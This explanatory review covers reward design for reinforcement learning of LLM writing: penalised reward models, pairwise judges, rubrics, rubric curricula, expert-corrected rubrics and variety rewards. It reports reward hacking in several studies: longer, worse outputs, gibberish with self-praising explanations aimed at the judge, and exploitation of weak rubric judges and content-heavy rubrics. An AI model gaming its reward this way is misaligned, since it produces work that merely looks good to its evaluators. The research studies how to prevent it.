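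The researchers trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on 200,000 pairs of texts labelled by people, and added a language model that checks each response against the user's requirements. A response passes only if it meets all of them. If it fails, the program subtracts a penalty large enough to put its reward below the group's average:

penalty = (n × highest failing score + n × gap − sum of all scores) / (n − number of failing responses)

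Here n is the number of responses in the group, and the gap is how far the highest-scoring failing response must fall below the new average. Suppose three stories score 7, 8 and 4 for quality, and the second breaks the word limit. With a gap of 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2, or 4. The rewards become 7, 4 and 4, with an average of 5, and GRPO gives the stories advantages of +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. Without the penalty, the story that broke the limit would have had the largest advantage, +0.98.

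The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B. Claude 4 Sonnet scored the responses on WritingBench. On WriteEval, a set of Chinese writing tasks, Claude 4 Opus compared each response with a reference answer that human experts had chosen from the responses of six other models. The last two benchmarks measure instruction following.

| Reward | WritingBench | WriteEval wins | ComplexBench | IF-Eval |
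|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.14 | 3.9% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Quality score only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Requirement check only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 6.4% | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| Quality score with penalty | 7.93 | 11.6% | 79.0% | 86.7% |

The paper's text reports a WritingBench score of 6.35 instead of 7.05 after training on quality alone. That run received the highest quality rewards during training, but its responses grew to an average of more than 1,400 tokens and followed instructions less well, a clear sign of reward hacking.

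People also judged the results on 200 WriteEval tasks. The version with the penalty won 45.5% of comparisons with the version trained on quality alone and 33.5% of comparisons with the version trained on the average, with ties counted separately. The published abstract of *RLMR* gives a win rate of 72.75%, which matches neither figure. WriteEval covers 30 genres and includes practical tasks such as a doctor's reply to a patient's thank-you letter, so these results are only partly about fiction.

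### Judges that compare two texts and give reasons

*Writing-Zero*, by researchers at Alibaba, uses a judge that reads two responses to the same prompt. The judge first writes down what matters for that prompt, then critiques both responses and scores each from 0 to 10.

The researchers trained the judge itself with RLVR, because a program can check whether the judge gave the higher score to the response that people preferred. A correct choice earned a reward of 1 if the scores differed by at least two points, and less if they were closer. A wrong choice earned −1. Before this, they fine-tuned the judge on critiques written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude favoured whichever response came first about 60% of the time, so the researchers showed it each pair in both orders and kept only the pairs it judged correctly both times.

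To train the writing model, the software picks one response from each group at random as a temporary reference. The judge compares each of the others with it, and a response gets an advantage of +1 if it wins and −1 if it doesn't. If nearly all the responses win or nearly all lose, the software discards the group, because the reference was probably unusually weak or strong.

The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-32B-Base this way and called it Writing-Zero. They trained another copy with GRPO and a Bradley-Terry reward model.

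| Training | WritingBench | Alibaba's own test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Comparing judge (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |

The model that scored highest on WritingBench had started to produce gibberish during training. It also added long explanations of how well its response met the user's request, about seven times as long as Writing-Zero's. The model scored much lower on Alibaba's own test, which used a reward model trained on human preferences for the test's 211 prompts.

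The Bradley-Terry model still judged fixed texts more accurately. On two sets of writing pairs, it picked the preferred response 64.7% and 62.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% and 54.8% for the comparing judge. The comparing judge's errors may have been harder for a policy to exploit, but the two runs also used different training algorithms, so the judge may not explain the whole difference between their results.

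Human readers evaluated Writing-R1 instead of Writing-Zero. Writing-R1 was trained with the same method, starting from a model already fine-tuned for writing. On 166 prompts, readers rated it better than its starting model 47 times, worse 13 times and about the same 106 times. They rated it better than a version trained with the Bradley-Terry reward model 28 times, worse 18 times and about the same 120 times. If those two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 18 would occur about 18% of the time. These results support training with a comparing judge, but give little evidence that it works better than a conventional reward model.

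Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, tested a similar judge on stories. Professional screenwriters picked the better continuation in more than 4,000 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro then made its own choices and explained them. On about 1,400 pairs, Gemini agreed with the screenwriters whichever continuation came first, and they fine-tuned the judge on these. They used the remaining pairs for reinforcement learning, along with other pairs on which several AI models had agreed.

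On 500 new pairs, the finished judge agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet agreed 62.0% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.0%, and a Bradley-Terry model of the same size as the judge 54.1%.

This seems to conflict with LitBench, where writing out reasons made one type of reward model less accurate. The amount of training data may explain the difference. LitBench supplied nearly 44,000 training pairs, and the Bradley-Terry model in *Writing-Zero* learned from about 200,000. When only a few thousand labelled pairs are available, a judge that reasons can use what it learned about stories in earlier training.

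Li and colleagues then used their judge to train a 72-billion-parameter model to continue stories from an outline, character profiles and earlier events. Human annotators compared its stories with those of other models on 300 new prompts.

| Compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| Standard training with a Bradley-Terry reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
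| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The large lead over the starting model is good evidence that the training improved the stories. The comparison with Gemini is weaker evidence about the judge, because the storytelling model also had extra pre-training on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text.

In a more controlled comparison, the researchers changed only the source of the reward. The version trained with the comparing judge beat the one trained with the Bradley-Terry model 62.7% of the time. But that Bradley-Terry model predicted screenwriters' choices barely better than chance, so a stronger one might have narrowed the gap.

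### Rubrics scored item by item

With a rubric, an AI judge decides whether the text meets each criterion, and a program combines the verdicts:

reward = (weight of good features present + weight of faults avoided) / total weight

Suppose a rubric for a ghost story gives a weight of 5 to an ending that follows from earlier events and 3 to a ghost with a clear motive. It also lists one fault, explaining the theme outright, with a weight of 2 that a story earns by avoiding it. A story that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the fault scores (5 + 2) / 10, or 0.7.

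A bad response can earn a high reward because the judge credits it with something it lacks, or because the rubric leaves out something that matters. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied these two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong AI judge. A panel of three stronger models not used in training then checked the judges' verdicts.

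Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly started to credit and measured what share of them, by weight, the whole panel rejected.

| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Rejected medical credits | Rejected science credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 76% to 83% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92% | 15% to 21% throughout | 19% to 28% throughout |

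The stronger judge reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They accepted responses that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims that were only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point required.

The researchers also found a warning sign that can be measured without a panel. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it would be to write the same responses without the rubric. As the policy learns the criteria, the probabilities with and without the rubric move closer together. In all four main runs, they were closest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising long after that peak.

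Even an accurate judge can't correct for what a rubric leaves out. The panel compared a model's responses before and after medical training with the strong judge. It preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's responses scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

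Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the balance of the rubrics may explain this result. About 90% of the weight rewarded responses for containing something, such as a fact or a warning, and only about 9% penalised errors or other faults. Rubrics for stories could easily have the same imbalance, because it is much easier to list what a story should include than every way it might be dull.

AI models made all these judgements. When the panel members applied rubrics, they agreed with human experts about as often as experts usually agree with one another, but their overall preferences without a rubric were not checked this way.

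### Adding criteria during training

If a policy eventually learns to exploit any fixed rubric, changing the rubric during training may help. Motwani and colleagues first trained five models, each on a single criterion for fiction, such as plot coherence. On average, the models kept getting better at their own criterion for 200 steps, but the overall quality of their stories peaked around step 100 and then declined.

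Their method, Rubric Curriculum RL, therefore adds a new criterion every 100 steps, up to 13. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the older ones share the rest equally. With five criteria, the newest gets 0.5 and each older one gets 0.125.

The judge is a frozen copy of the model from before training. For each criterion, it compares every pair of stories in a group, and a story's reward is the share of the other stories it beats. Comparisons can still separate stories when all of them are good, whereas absolute scores might all reach the maximum. But comparisons take more computation. A group of eight stories has 28 pairs, so using all 13 criteria takes 364 comparisons per prompt.

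The researchers compared a Qwen3-4B model trained this way with one trained on a fixed rubric and absolute scores. The table shows how often AI judges preferred each trained model's stories to the original model's.

| Benchmark and judge | Fixed rubric | Rubric Curriculum RL |
|---|---|---|
| FictionBench, GPT-5.2 | 57.5% | 73.9% |
| Creative Writing v3, GPT-5.2 | 61.1% | 69.3% |
| Creative Writing v3, Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.7% | 59.2% |
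| Creative Writing v3, DeepSeek V3.2 | 53.9% | 65.4% |

Most of the gain seems to come from comparing stories instead of giving them absolute scores. The model trained with comparisons but with all the criteria in use from the start still won 69.6% of the time on FictionBench and 68.2% on Creative Writing v3, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. The order of the criteria also affected the results, with win rates on Creative Writing v3 ranging from 51.4% to 72.1% across three random orders.

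Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from the original model and one from the model trained with the full method. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, compared with the roughly 38% expected if each had chosen independently at the same overall rate. These results show that training improved the stories, but not that the changing rubric worked better than a fixed one, because the trained model was compared only with the original.

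### Rubrics corrected with expert writing

In October 2026, Meta researchers argued in *Aligning Autoresearch* that standard reinforcement learning is already enough to train superhuman writing ability. They see the reward as the obstacle, because AI judges overrate typical AI prose and underrate expert writing. They add that training on mathematics and code does not obviously improve writing and may make it worse. Li and colleagues at Alibaba similarly call unreliable rewards a fundamental bottleneck for story generation.

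The Meta researchers tested ordinary judges on academic papers. They removed one section from each paper, such as the abstract or the conclusion, and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write a replacement of similar length. Both models then compared the replacements with the originals, seeing each pair in both orders. They preferred the AI-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When GPT-5.6 designed the instructions for generating each section's rubric, the AI-written version always scored higher.

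To correct the rubrics, the researchers started with a prompt that tells a language model how to write a rubric for a given section, and improved it in a loop:

1. A model writes a rubric for each missing section.
2. A judge uses the rubric to score the human original and an AI-written version.
3. Another model, Kimi K2.6, examines the scores and the judge's reasons, then rewrites the prompt to widen the human version's lead.

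The researchers told Kimi to look for real differences in quality and avoid superficial signs of who had written the text. They ran seven rounds on 32 sections from eight papers and tested the rubrics on 20 sections from five other papers. On the test sections, the human originals at first scored 4.2 points lower than the AI versions on a ten-point scale, but by the fifth round they scored 2.76 points higher.

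The original rubrics listed claims and results that a section should mention, much like the medical rubrics that mostly rewarded content for being present. AI models scored well by summarizing the whole paper in every section, while human authors lost points for leaving details to other sections. The corrected rubrics counted such omissions as good judgement. Keeping to the section's purpose carried more than a third of the weight, and one misplaced detail limited the score on that criterion to 5 out of 10.

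The method assumes that the human originals are better. For academic papers, that assumption depends partly on an AI model, because Meta's Muse Spark chose the 13 papers by rating the writing in 400 candidates.

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B on 2,244 missing sections. After the first round, they developed new rubrics to target the model's remaining weaknesses and trained it again with both sets of rubrics. They kept a third set for testing. GPT-5.6, which was not the judge during training, scored the results on a scale where the human original gets 10.

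| Model | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After the first round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After the second round | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude 5.5 Opus | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |

The first round raised the model's score on the rubrics used for training, lowered it on the second set, and left it unchanged on the third. This suggests that the model had partly learned to satisfy one particular set of criteria. After the second round, it also improved on the third set, which is better evidence of a real gain because the model had never trained on that set.

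The 63.5% to 84.6% result comes only from academic papers, but the researchers also applied their method to fiction. They used novels by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners to correct the rubrics, so here the evidence of quality did not come from an AI model. Qwen3.5-27B read about 2,500 words of a novel and wrote roughly the next 300. Training raised its score from 2.8 to 8.2, while the next-best model, Claude 5 Opus, scored 6.8. But the researchers trained it for one round and tested it with the same set of rubrics. On Wikipedia sections, its score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0.

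Corrected rubrics also need a capable judge. When Qwen3.5-27B applied the rubrics for stories and Wikipedia sections, it scored AI text above the human originals, while stronger judges scored the originals higher.

The human evaluation was small, and the researchers did the judging themselves. In blind comparisons based on their own papers, they preferred the trained model's academic sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2. For stories, they preferred the trained model by 19 to 1. These margins are too large to be due to chance, but independent readers might judge differently. The researchers also did not compare the trained model's writing with the human originals or with texts by stronger models, so this evaluation doesn't support the claim that it writes better than Claude or nearly as well as the experts.

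### Sameness and rewards for variety

A reward can improve individual stories while making them more alike. Suppose a judge scores first-person stories slightly higher, and each update raises the odds of first-person narration by 5%. A policy that starts with 1% of its stories in the first person will reach 57% after 100 updates and more than 99% after 200. Each story may still be good, but a user who asks for several will find them repetitive.

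Motwani and colleagues cite Kirk and colleagues (2024), who found that RLHF made models' responses less varied than ordinary fine-tuning did. In Motwani and colleagues' own experiments, training on a fixed rubric reduced entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the model's next token is, to 73% of its starting value. The stories repeated more phrases, and some contained stray words in other languages. With Rubric Curriculum RL, entropy fell only to 93%. But entropy is only a rough guide to variety in fiction, because a model can tell the same plot in many different words.

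Training can also change a model's style in ways that the judge does not penalise. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, training on the story rubric doubled the average length of the model's sentences. The researchers then multiplied the rubric reward by a second score, which a program calculated by comparing 12 features of the text with the same features of the human author's passage. Each feature got full marks if it was close enough to the human value, and lower marks the further away it was.

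| Feature | Human authors | Before training | Rubric only | Rubric and program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs per passage | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Different words as a share of all words | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The program reversed most of these shifts but did not restore the range of vocabulary. These averages measure the model's style and do not show how much one story differs from another.

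Developers can reward variety directly, but the results so far are mixed. When Motwani and colleagues added an exploration bonus to their method, the model's win rate fell from 73.9% to 60.0% on FictionBench and from 69.3% to 48.9% on Creative Writing v3. Its score on a third writing benchmark rose from 80.9 to 82.2. All three benchmarks measure quality, so the model may have become more varied in ways they did not detect.

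*Aligning Autoresearch* cites Chung and colleagues (2025), who had more success by changing how preference training weights its examples. Good responses counted for more in training if they differed from other responses to the same prompt. Their best model, with 8 billion parameters, produced stories about as varied as a set of human-written ones, with little loss of quality.
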